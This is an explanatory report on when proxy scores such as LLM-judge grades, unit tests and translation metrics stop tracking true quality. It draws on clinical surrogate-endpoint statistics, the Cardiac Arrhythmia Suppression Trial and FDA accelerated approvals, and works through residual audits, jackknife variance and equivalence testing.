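# How to tell when a proxy score no longer tracks quality: residuals, extrapolation flags and hold-out audits

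## Proxy scores, the quality they stand for, and the residual between them

A proxy score is an easily obtained measurement that people use in place of a quality they care about but can't practically measure every time. Medicine has long used such measurements, called surrogate endpoints. A drug trial, for example, may measure cholesterol because waiting for deaths from heart disease would take years. Finding out whether a chatbot's reply helped the user is also slow and expensive, so developers have a second language model grade the reply (an "LLM judge") or, for code, run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code returns the expected output. Either measurement can diverge from the quality it stands for. If a judge gives higher marks to longer replies, a chatbot that writes long replies will score well whether or not users find the length useful.

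The target quality, written Y*, is the quality the proxy stands for, such as real usefulness to a user. It can't be observed directly, so a team collects a reference label, Y, on a small sample of outputs. This label is a more expensive and more trusted measurement, such as an expert's rating, and some papers call it the oracle label. The source is whatever produced the outputs, such as a model, a prompt or a model version. Papers often call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

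The step from Y to Y* is easy to forget. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a framework for checking LLM judges against small labelled samples, assumes that Y and Y* agree on average and treats the choice of label as a governance question outside the statistics. In its benchmark, the trusted label was a grade from GPT-5 and the proxy score was a grade from GPT-4.1 nano, which was about sixteen times cheaper. A good result there means agreement with GPT-5, but not necessarily with users. Human labels can be unreliable too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared LLM judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. Each comparison had only one user's vote, so a mismatch could be the judge's mistake or an odd vote.

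### Calibration and residual

The proxy score S and the label Y rarely share a scale. A judge may grade out of 10 while the experts rate from 0 to 1. A calibration, f, is a rule that predicts the reference label from the proxy score, and it is fitted to a set of labelled outputs called the calibration sample. A common fitting method is isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score should never predict a lower quality. Suppose the expert labels average 0.60 for replies scored 6, 0.72 for those scored 7, and 0.68 for those scored 8. The drop from 7 to 8 violates the assumption, so the method pools those two groups and predicts their combined average for both, which is 0.70 if the groups are equally large. Pooling does not change the overall average.

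This step earns its keep. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, Landesberg and Narayan found that calibration cut the error in estimated mean quality by 72 percent. When they treated raw judge scores as quality, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repeated runs. (Both figures leave out one deliberately bad chatbot, which comes up again below.)

The residual is the reference label minus the calibrated prediction, Y − f(S). A negative residual means that the proxy flatters the output.

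### Three chatbots

Say a team fits its calibration on chatbot A, whose true mean quality is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the fit preserves the average, A's calibrated mean is also 0.70 and its residuals average zero. The fitting method guarantees this result for A, so it doesn't show whether the residuals would average zero for any other chatbot.

The team then builds chatbot B and reuses the calibration. B's calibrated mean is 0.78, but its true mean is 0.66, so the average residual is 0.66 − 0.78 = −0.12. A team that goes by the score will believe that B beats A by 0.08 when it really loses by 0.04. An ordinary difference in style could cause this. B might write longer, more confident replies, and the judge might rate them higher than users do.

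Chatbot C's residuals average exactly zero, so its calibrated mean is right. However, they average +0.10 in the lower half of its scores and −0.10 in the upper half. The calibration is therefore safe for estimating C's overall mean, but anyone who uses the score to choose which replies to show, and keeps the upper half, gets replies that are on average 0.10 worse than predicted.

### Why a high correlation rules none of this out

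A proxy score can rank two chatbots wrongly even when it correlates well with the labels, although that correlation is the usual defence of the score. Correlation measures whether outputs with higher scores tend to have higher quality, and a constant gap between prediction and quality does not affect it. Suppose that every reply from B is worth exactly 0.12 less than its prediction and that A's predictions are perfect. Within each chatbot, the correlation between prediction and quality is then 1. If the team pools equal numbers of replies from both, and the predictions for each chatbot have a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation is still about 0.96, and the ranking is still wrong. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for this outcome, in which a better score comes with a worse result despite a good correlation.

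C passes the same check nearly as easily. If its predictions are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, and the residuals are +0.10 in the lower half and −0.10 in the upper half, the correlation is about 0.87. Yet the predictions average 0.30 higher for the upper half of the replies than for the lower half, when the real difference is 0.10.

Machine translation offers a real example of a system whose proxy score overstates its quality. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) studied XCOMET, an automatic translation score that had the best correlation with human judgment in a 2023 competition (0.65 on individual Chinese-to-English segments, which is very high for that field). The human ratings came from experts who marked errors by severity, so values closer to zero are better. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating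 of −5.2 for translations from Lan-BridgeMT, the best of the fifteen systems by human rating, and −10.2 for those from NLLB-Greedy, the worst. When a single calibration was used to predict human ratings from XCOMET scores for all fifteen systems, the predicted mean was about 2.0 points too high for NLLB-Greedy and about 0.8 too low for Lan-BridgeMT. NLLB-Greedy ranked twelfth by XCOMET and fifteenth by human rating.

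A high rate of agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that, for right-or-wrong grading, a judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of a model's answers can still misstate that model's average by 1 − r in either direction. At 84 percent agreement, the judge could score one model 0.16 too high and another 0.16 too low, so their scores would have to differ by more than 0.32 to be sure of their order. This is the worst case, where all the mistakes on a model's answers shift its score in the same direction, and in practice some mistakes cancel. But leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, and guaranteeing their order would then require agreement above 99 percent for each model.

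### New prompts, or a new meaning for the same score

There are two quite different things that can change between chatbot A's test and chatbot B's, and people tend to run them together.

Suppose the prompts change, so that A was calibrated on casual questions but users now ask it about their tax returns. Its replies get worse, the judge's scores fall, and the true mean drops to 0.55. If the calibrated mean also drops to 0.55, the calibration still works, because the average residual is still zero. This condition is called mean transport.

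Or the prompts can stay the same, word for word, while a given score comes to mean something else. This is B's case. An 8 from B is worth less than an 8 from A, because B writes a different kind of reply and the judge's bias interacts with it. The translation systems above all worked on the same test sentences, so a change of input cannot explain why a 0.7 meant such different things. Landesberg and Narayan found the same with a judge and its own work: when GPT-4o mini graded code that it had written itself, with unit tests as the reference label, the average residual was −0.065. (Unit tests are a proxy score in one evaluation and the trusted label in another. The terms describe a role, and the same instrument can play either.)

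A dashboard that flags unusual prompts will not detect this. Correcting for one known bias does not permanently fix it either. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), an evaluation of methods for reducing judge bias, the bias towards long answers varies by model family, so a correction calibrated to one provider may not transfer to another.

### The ways a proxy fails

Landesberg and Narayan list three ways for a calibration to go bad, and they treat selection as a separate hazard. Together these make four.

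1. The meaning of a score differs by source. B is the example. The score may still sort B's own replies correctly, which makes the problem hard to see for a team that only ever looks at B.
2. Outputs leave the labelled range. Suppose no reply in A's calibration sample scored above 9, and a new chatbot gets 9.5 all day. Isotonic regression has nothing to fit up there and repeats its last value, so the prediction at 9.5 equals the prediction at 9, whatever the truth is.
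3. The meaning drifts over time. The provider updates the model behind the judge, or users come to expect more, and last year's calibration no longer fits even chatbot A.
4. Selection favours the proxy's errors. If a team scores fifty versions of a prompt and keeps the winner, the winner is on top partly because it is good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it.

These can easily occur together. A team that tunes a chatbot against its judge for months may well end up with a new style of reply, scores higher than any in its labeled data, and a winner it picked for the wrong reasons.

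### What takes new labels to find out

Outputs outside the labelled range are the easiest problem to catch, because the team can compare the new scores, or features such as reply length, with those in the calibration sample without collecting new reference labels. It can also have the judge grade the old calibration outputs again to see whether the judge has changed. The team knows how many versions it tried before picking one, so it knows that selection took place, but not how much damage it did.

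The rest takes labels, for a reason that is pure arithmetic. The error in B's mean is

mean of Y − mean of f(S) = mean of (Y − f(S)),

which is the average residual, and the residual contains Y. A million more scored replies from B would pin down the 0.78 very precisely and leave the −0.12 exactly where it was. If B's scores also stay inside the range that A's sample covered, no comparison of score ranges will raise a warning. The same goes for C: only labels in both halves of its scores reveal the +0.10 and the −0.10. Drift in what users want, with the judge unchanged, needs fresh labels too.

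Adding a second judge partly solves this problem. When two judges disagree about which chatbot is better, at least one of them is wrong, and a team can learn this without labels. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both judges can make the same mistake. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems in which human votes showed a clear winner and gave them to three low-cost judges from different providers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human verdict on 22 pairs, but both got the same remaining pair wrong, so comparing them did not reveal the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a firm conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Asking a second judge to confirm Luna's conclusions removed most of the wrong ones, but left a conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs. A team without human votes cannot tell whether its judge performs like Luna or like the other two.

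### Level claims and ranking claims

A level claim states how good a source is: B's mean quality is 0.78. A ranking claim states which source is better: B beats A. People often make both from the same table of scores, but the two claims fail under different conditions. For a level claim to hold, the average residual of that one source has to be zero. For a ranking claim, what matters is the difference between two average residuals:

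true gap = calibrated gap + (B's average residual − A's average residual)

−0.04 = 0.08 + (−0.12 − 0)

If A's average residual had also been −0.12, both average scores would be wrong but the ranking would be correct. Dorner and colleagues make the general point that judge bias can distort rankings only when it differs between models.

An estimated level can be badly wrong even when the ranking is right. Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark included a chatbot that they instructed to give confusing, low-quality replies. Under a calibration fitted on an ordinary chatbot, its average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still correctly ranked last, and they kept the ranking but refused to report the level.

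A system can also be ranked wrongly when its own level is accurate. Among the translation systems studied by von Däniken and colleagues, ONLINE-A had the most accurate level, off by only 0.03 points after calibration. It still fell from sixth place to eighth because the metric overrated the two systems just behind it. Checking one source's residuals is enough for a claim about its level, but a claim about its rank also requires checking its competitors' residuals.

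The worst case for rankings arises when the models being ranked are better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge marks two-option questions by its own answers, and every model gets right everything the judge gets right, then the judge's ranking is the exact reverse of the true one. This happens because a model loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Real models don't fully meet the second condition, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, its answers were 79 percent accurate and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

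People usually choose a judge using benchmarks that mostly count how often it picks the better of two replies. But the accuracy of a ranking depends more on which systems the judge's mistakes affect. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judge set-ups score the replies of 63 systems to 500 instructions, then compared the resulting order with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The judges that did better on single pairs were not always the ones that ranked systems better, though the prompts differed slightly between the two tests and some judges may have been overfitted to the single-pair benchmark.

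Han and Kim show how weak the connection can be. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual votes (0.30 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet its ranking of nine systems had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna's ranking of the same systems, based on the same prompts and replies, had a correlation of only 0.17. With just nine systems, swapping a few pairs changes these correlations considerably. Still, a team that had picked Luna would have had a complete, orderly ranking with almost no relation to the voters' preferences.

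## Conditions under which a proxy can stand in for its target

Statisticians who design clinical trials worked out when a proxy can replace its target long before anyone used language models to grade replies. They compare treatments and a chatbot team compares sources, but both must decide whether a better proxy score under B than under A is evidence of a better outcome. The conditions the statisticians proposed range from very demanding to nearly minimal. A team with good reason to believe that a demanding condition holds can conclude a lot about a new source without labelling any of its output. A minimal condition is easier to satisfy but supports fewer conclusions.

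### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the most famous of the demanding conditions. Some of his colleagues were content with a measurement that correlated well with the true endpoint. Prentice wanted a surrogate to support a specific inference: if two treatments don't differ on the surrogate, they don't differ on the true endpoint either. To secure this, he required that among patients with the same surrogate value, the choice of treatment makes no difference to the outcome. For scored replies, this becomes

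distribution of Y given S and the source = distribution of Y given S.

Replies that score 8, for example, must have the same distribution of quality labels whichever chatbot wrote them. Prentice stated this condition for rates of death or disease over time. He also required the surrogate (the proxy) to predict the outcome, since otherwise a difference in the surrogate would not indicate a difference in the outcome.

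His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers hoped to count diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the excluded cancers carry almost no risk of death, because the count would miss any lives that screening saved among women with those cancers. It must also be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had screening. Including fairly small tumours helps meet the first requirement but risks violating the second.

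The criterion also makes a surrogate valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure readings might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which work by a different route. So any claim that an LLM judge is valid must name the sources it is valid for. A judge might satisfy the criterion when comparing two prompts given to the same model but fail it when comparing two models from different companies.

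If the criterion holds and the calibration is accurate over the relevant scores, a team can use the scores alone to report B's mean, compare B with A, estimate what share of B's replies fall below some standard, and pick replies by score. The scores can still mislead about individual cases, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example where this happens even though the criterion holds for the population. Molenberghs et al. (2002) also point out that Prentice's requirement matches his definition of a surrogate exactly only when the endpoints are binary.

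### Mean sufficiency

A team that only cares about averages doesn't need the whole spread of labels to match. Mean sufficiency, in the form Landesberg and Narayan use, requires only that the expected label depends on nothing but the score:

mean of Y given the prompt, the reply and S = mean of Y given S.

Suppose chatbot D makes a lot of jokes. Half of users would rate any of its replies that scores 8 at 0.50 and half would rate it at 0.90, whereas users agree on 0.70 for A's replies with that score. Prentice's criterion fails because the spread differs, but the expected label is 0.70 for both chatbots. If the expected labels also match at every other score, the team can safely report D's mean and use the score to select replies, but it can't estimate from the scores how many users D annoys.

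Mean sufficiency is stricter than Prentice's criterion in another respect. It has to hold for every prompt and reply, not just for comparisons between sources. If a judge overrates long replies, mean sufficiency fails even when every chatbot writes long replies equally often. Prentice's criterion could still hold, because the mix of long and short replies at each score might be the same for every chatbot. So neither condition implies the other.

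One way to address a length bias is to calibrate on the reply's length as well as its score. Landesberg and Narayan found that this helped with ranking claims but not with level claims. The share of chatbot pairs in the right order rose from 91.8 to 94.4 percent, but the typical error in the estimated means grew slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error figures leave out their deliberately bad chatbot.

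### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) wanted to estimate the long-term effects of programmes such as job training without waiting to observe them. Any single early result, such as employment after three months, is unlikely to capture a programme's whole effect. They therefore combined several early results into a prediction of the long-term outcome, which they called the surrogate index.

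The effect on the index equals the average long-term effect under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- Within the experiment, nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare.
- Among people with the same early results and the same background, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome. This is Prentice's criterion again, but for a whole bundle of proxies and with background characteristics taken into account.
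- The link between early results and long-term outcome is the same in the experiment as in the older data that supplied the prediction rule.

The index is therefore easier to defend than a single surrogate because no proxy has to account for the whole effect alone, but harder because a prediction rule fitted on one dataset has to hold on another. A chatbot team makes the same assumption when it fits a calibration on A and reuses it on B, and that assumption failed for B.

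Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of programme, and they could establish it only because they already had all nine years of results.

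Using more proxies doesn't remove every problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the method can overstate long-term effects even when a treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early results. Say a video service turns on autoplay and wants to know whether more subscribers will stay next year. Devoted users watch more and are also more likely to stay. Autoplay pushes some less devoted users up to ten hours a week, so people who watch ten hours with autoplay are less devoted on average, and more likely to leave, than people who watch ten hours without it. Because nobody has measured devotion, a prediction based on the old link between hours and staying will overestimate how many autoplay users stay.

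### Mean transport

Mean transport is the condition that the average residual stays zero when a team reuses a calibration. It involves no causal claim and rests only on the identity derived earlier, that the error in a source's calibrated mean equals its average residual. That identity holds regardless of how the judge works or what shape the calibration has, even if the proxy is random.

Landesberg and Narayan split the average residual into two parts. Write μ_A(S) for the true average label of A's replies at a given score, and μ_B(S) for the same thing with B's replies. Then, averaging over B's scores,

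average residual = mean of (μ_B(S) − μ_A(S)) + mean of (μ_A(S) − f(S)).

The difference between μ_B and μ_A is the change in what a score means, and the difference between μ_A and f is the error in fitting the calibration to A. If B's −0.12 were −0.10 from the change in meaning and −0.02 from fitting error, more labels on A's replies could remove the −0.02, provided they covered the scores that B gets, but would not reduce the −0.10.

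Mean transport is weaker than Prentice's criterion because it requires only one average to be zero, while the criterion requires the whole distribution of labels to match at each score. If the criterion holds, μ_B equals μ_A at every score, so the average difference is zero and an accurate calibration carries over. But mean transport can hold when the criterion fails. Chatbot C's positive and negative residuals cancel out, so it satisfies mean transport even though it violates the criterion at almost every score.

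A team can estimate a single average by labeling a random sample of B's replies, subtracting the predictions and taking the mean. Landesberg and Narayan contrast this with surrogacy in Prentice's sense, which they call uncheckable. That is a little too strong, because Prentice suggested fitting a regression to data on both endpoints to see whether the treatment still predicts death among patients with the same surrogate value. But this check needs enough labels at every surrogate value, and a regression that finds no dependence may just lack data. It also needs the true endpoint, which in medicine takes years to arrive, and that delay is why people wanted a surrogate. A chatbot team usually has it easier because it can buy some labels this week, even though they are expensive.

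Mean transport is equivalent to the calibrated mean being right, so assuming it for an unlabelled chatbot means assuming the conclusion. Prentice's criterion, by contrast, could be argued for in advance from knowledge of how a disease or a judge works. Mean transport becomes useful only once there are labels from the new source. Even then, it covers only that source's average label in that period, and that average may be wrong if the raters are.

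### The surrogate paradox

People who trust a proxy without labels often rely on a causal argument, which has three premises:

1. The treatment raises the proxy on average.
2. Raising the proxy never harms anyone's outcome.
3. The treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy.

Therefore, the argument goes, the treatment can't do harm on average, and it helps if the proxy matters to anyone.

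It sounds airtight, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that in 90 percent of people the treatment raises the proxy by 1, and that for these people the proxy has no effect on the outcome. In the other 10 percent the treatment lowers the proxy by 1, and each unit of the proxy is worth 1 unit of outcome. All three premises are true. The averages are

change in proxy = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

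change in outcome = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.

The treatment looks like a clear success on the proxy but leaves people worse off. Someone who knew only the averages, a proxy gain of 0.8 and a benefit of 0.1 per unit of proxy, might predict a benefit of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. That prediction is too high by 0.18, because the treatment lowers the proxy in the people for whom it matters and raises it only in the others.

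A chatbot update might add friendly detail to casual answers, where users don't need it, and trim the answers to medical and legal questions, where they do. If casual questions make up most of the traffic, the average score rises while the product gets worse.

The argument has an additional problem when the proxy is an LLM judge's score. A drug may prevent a stroke by lowering blood pressure, but raising a judge's score from 7 to 8 does not itself help the user. The reply determines both the score and the user's experience, so the premise that there is no other path is false. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat the score as a second measurement of the reply rather than an intermediate step towards quality.

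The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave a general account of the paradox in 2013 and proposed three questions, listed in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, for anyone considering a surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because something else affects both? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? The worked example above shows the last problem. For a chatbot, the bypassing route could be invented facts that the judge doesn't detect. The shared cause could be general ability. Stronger models tend to write more fluently and also get more right, so fluency predicts quality across models, but an update that adds only fluency won't make the answers more correct. If the answer to all three is "probably not",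 one can be more confident in the surrogate. But this is a judgement call, and the person making it usually wants the treatment to work.

There are also formal conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates a set from Parast and colleagues (2024). For chatbots A and B, they come to this:

- Higher scores go with higher quality.
- Whatever cutoff one picks, B has at least as large a share of replies above it as A does.
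- At every score, B's replies are at least as good as A's.

To prove this, we first shift the scores of A's replies to match B's, keeping A's quality at each score. Since the scores only move up and quality rises with score, average quality can't fall. We then replace A's quality at each score with B's, which is at least as good, so the average again can't fall. The result is B, so B's average quality is at least as high as A's.

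In the worked example, the condition on cutoffs fails if everybody starts at the same level, because a tenth of the treated people end up below every untreated person despite the higher average. A team can check for this using only the scores, by comparing the two groups' distributions as well as their means. Chatbot B may well pass that check, but it fails the condition on quality at each score, which a team needs labels to test. Statisticians have also worried about how hard such conditions are to check. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes criteria that involve only observed data and presents this as their advantage over previous ones.

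### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A well-known misleading surrogate is the suppression of extra heartbeats. Some heart attack survivors develop frequent premature beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing these beats would reduce sudden deaths. It used encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

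The trial's design favoured the proxy. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only patients whose extra beats could be suppressed went on to the randomised stage, as *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) describes. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required suppression at 80 to 90 percent. These patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

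The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it early too, again because of excess deaths.

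The worked example with the 90 and 10 percent can't explain this result, because every patient in the randomised stage had already responded to a drug, so there was no obvious group whose extra beats got worse. If the suppression lasted, then either suppressing the beats was itself harmful to some patients or the drugs killed patients in some other way. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported that the mechanism remained unknown. It also reported no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or several other non-fatal events. The trial exposed the problem by counting deaths, and adding those other measurements as further proxies would not have done so.

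### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

One trial shows that a surrogate can fail badly, but not how often surrogates fail. Cancer drug approvals provide more cases. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs that improve a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, if the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial. In this report's terms, the FDA acts on the proxy score and asks for the reference labels afterwards.

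In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use and with more than five years of follow-up. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports that 20 of them (43 percent) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Another 19 had not improved survival or quality of life, and results for the other seven were still missing, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). Those seven trials were still running after a median of 6.3 years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

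A later study covers more approvals. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 up to November 2024. The proportion that counts as confirmed depends heavily on who does the confirming:

| Outcome | Number of the 90 approvals |
|---|---|
| FDA converted to regular approval | 51 |
| Confirmatory trials still under way | 23 |
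| Withdrawn | 16 |
| Evidence of longer survival, whatever the approval's status | 27 |

Only 25 of the 51 converted approvals had evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogates. A surrogate can legitimately measure something patients value besides survival, but a second surrogate that has the same weaknesses as the first is poor confirmation.

These figures don't measure how often the surrogate paradox occurs, because the paradox requires harm and most of the unconfirmed drugs have only not shown a benefit. For 33 of the 90 approvals, Naci and colleagues classed the effect on survival as unknown, often because the trial had no control group or the data were immature. Their model estimated that four of the approved uses shortened patients' lives on average, but it used the survival estimates whether or not they were statistically significant. A broader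 count is consistent with the other two. Among 102 confirmatory trials for cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022, 34 found a survival benefit, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement.

Patients take the drugs in the meantime, and Naci and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, received a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. They made up 17 percent of Medicare patients who got early access, and in 2020 the share was closer to 26 percent.

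## Testing the average residual of each source

Mean transport concerns a single average, so a team can test it like any other average. Landesberg and Narayan built their framework around such a test, and the January 2026 version of their paper describes the procedure and reports a large experiment. The test is easy to run, but teams can easily read too much into a pass.

### The procedure, worked for chatbot B

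1. Fit the calibration on labelled replies from one source, here chatbot A, and then freeze it.
2. Draw a random sample of replies from the new source, B, and collect a reference label for each.
3. Subtract the calibrated prediction from each label to get the residuals.
4. Average the residuals and run a one-sample t-test, which compares that average with zero.
5. If there are several new sources, make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests.
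6. Increase the margin of error to allow for the fact that the calibration is itself an estimate.

Say the team labels 100 of B's replies, and the residuals average −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error, which is the typical error in an average of 100 such residuals, is

0.25 / √100 = 0.025,

and the t statistic is

t = −0.12 / 0.025 = −4.8.

If B's true average residual were zero, fewer than one sample in 100,000 would give an average this far from zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average residual is −0.17 to −0.07, so the calibrated mean of 0.78 is clearly too high.

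The ranking is less certain. B's calibrated lead over A was 0.08. Subtracting 0.07 to 0.17 would leave B somewhere between 0.01 ahead and 0.09 behind, even if A's mean is exactly right. So 100 labels are enough to reject the level claim, but they leave a small chance that B is slightly better than A.

The labelled sample has to be random. A team that relies on ratings volunteered by users learns only about the users who bother to rate, who may be the angriest or the most pleased. The documentation for *CJE*, the software that accompanies the paper, warns that voluntary ratings and hand-picked cases can silently reverse a comparison. A team may deliberately label some kinds of reply more often than others, as long as it records the labelling rates and weights each residual by the inverse of its rate. If it labels 80 percent of the replies that the judge passed and 20 percent of those that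 the judge failed, each labelled pass counts for 1.25 replies and each labelled fail for 5.

The formula also treats the 100 labels as independent. If they covered four replies from each of 25 users, and residuals from the same user had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise to about 0.034 and t would shrink to about −3.5. *CJE* groups replies to the same prompt for a similar reason.

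Finally, the team has to keep B's audit labels out of the calibration. If it fitted the curve to those labels, B's residuals would average zero for the same reason A's do, and B would pass the test automatically.

### Allowing for an uncertain calibration

The t value of −4.8 does not account for uncertainty in the calibration. The team fitted the calibration curve to a limited number of A's replies, and a different sample would have given a slightly different curve.

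The plain t-test is enough if the team only wants to know whether this particular curve gives the right mean for B, because the team plans to use the curve with whatever errors it has. A failure could then come from a poor fit to A's replies instead of a difference between A and B, so the team has to include the uncertainty in the fit before concluding that a score means something different for B.

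Landesberg and Narayan do this by refitting. They split the calibration sample into groups, leave out one group at a time, and recompute the average residual with each new curve. Suppose that five refits put B's average residual at −0.110, −0.125, −0.118, −0.131 and −0.116. These average −0.120, and their squared differences from that average add up to 0.000266. With five groups, the formula for this method, called the jackknife, multiplies the sum by 4/5:

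variance from the calibration = (4/5) × 0.000266 ≈ 0.00021.

The variance from the audit labels is 0.025² = 0.000625. The two variances add up to about 0.00084, which makes the standard error 0.029 and t about −4.1, so B still fails easily.

The jackknife isn't entirely reliable. In the same paper, its 95 percent intervals around the calibrated means contained the true value only 70 to 89 percent of the time. Intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the calibration did far worse, at 15 to 52 percent. A bootstrap, which refits the calibration on hundreds or thousands of randomly resampled versions of the data, reached 93 to 99 percent when combined with a correction for bias. The jackknife's weakness matters less in an audit of 100 labels, because noise in the audit labels usually outweighs noise in the calibration curve. But if a result falls near the threshold, the bootstrap is the safer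 choice.

### Testing several sources

A team that tests four unbiased sources at the usual 5 percent level has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each source then fails only if its p-value is below 0.0125, so the absolute value of t must exceed about 2.5 instead of 2.0. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the sources that fail.

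Either correction makes it easier for a source to pass. This is reasonable if the main worry is wrongly flagging a good source, but here missing a biased source is often the greater danger. With four sources, Bonferroni increases the number of labels needed to detect a given bias by about 40 percent.

### What a pass is worth

When a source passes, the team has learned that its sample didn't show a bias large enough to stand out from the noise. To have an 80 percent chance of failing the source, the test needs a bias of at least about

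(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / √(number of labels).

The 1.96 is the threshold that the result must cross at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 adds enough room to cross it in 80 percent of samples. With B's standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| Labels | Bias detected 80 percent of the time | Chance that a source with a bias of 0.05 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 85% |
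| 50 | 0.10 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 48% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 19% |
| 1,225 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

The number of labels needed rises with the square of the precision, so halving the detectable bias takes four times as many. If the judge tracked the labels more closely and the standard deviation of the residuals halved to 0.125, a quarter of the labels would be enough. A team can roughly estimate this standard deviation from the residuals in A's calibration sample before buying any new labels.

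Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels per source. Even 50 labels would detect a bias as large as B's about 92 percent of the time. But they set the framework's default thresholds for evaluations meant to detect differences in quality of about 0.02, and a source with a bias of that size would pass an audit of 100 labels about 87 percent of the time. The recommended audit can therefore miss a bias larger than the difference the team wants to measure.

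An example in the software's earlier documentation shows how people can read too much into a pass. Landesberg gave the output of an audit with 48 samples, an average error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The status was PASS, which the documentation said meant the calibration was still valid. But the interval also allows for a bias of 0.05 in either direction, which is larger than B's true deficit of 0.04 against A.

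Treating a pass as proof creates a bad incentive too. A team that would like its calibration to pass can simply buy fewer labels.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test removes this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin, the largest bias it can tolerate, and a source passes only if the data rule out a larger bias in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, one for bias below the negative margin and one for bias above the positive margin. Running both at the 5 percent level is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

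For the audit with 48 samples, the 90 percent interval would run from about −0.04 to +0.05, so the source would pass with a margin of 0.06. With a margin of 0.02, the result is best called inconclusive, because the interval includes both negligible and intolerable biases. A source has clearly failed only when its whole interval lies outside the margin, as B's does for any margin up to about 0.07.

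An equivalence test also helps when there are many labels. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.0025, so a source with an average residual of 0.006 has a t of 2.4 and fails the ordinary test. A bias that small doesn't matter to a team with a margin of 0.02, and the source passes the equivalence test.

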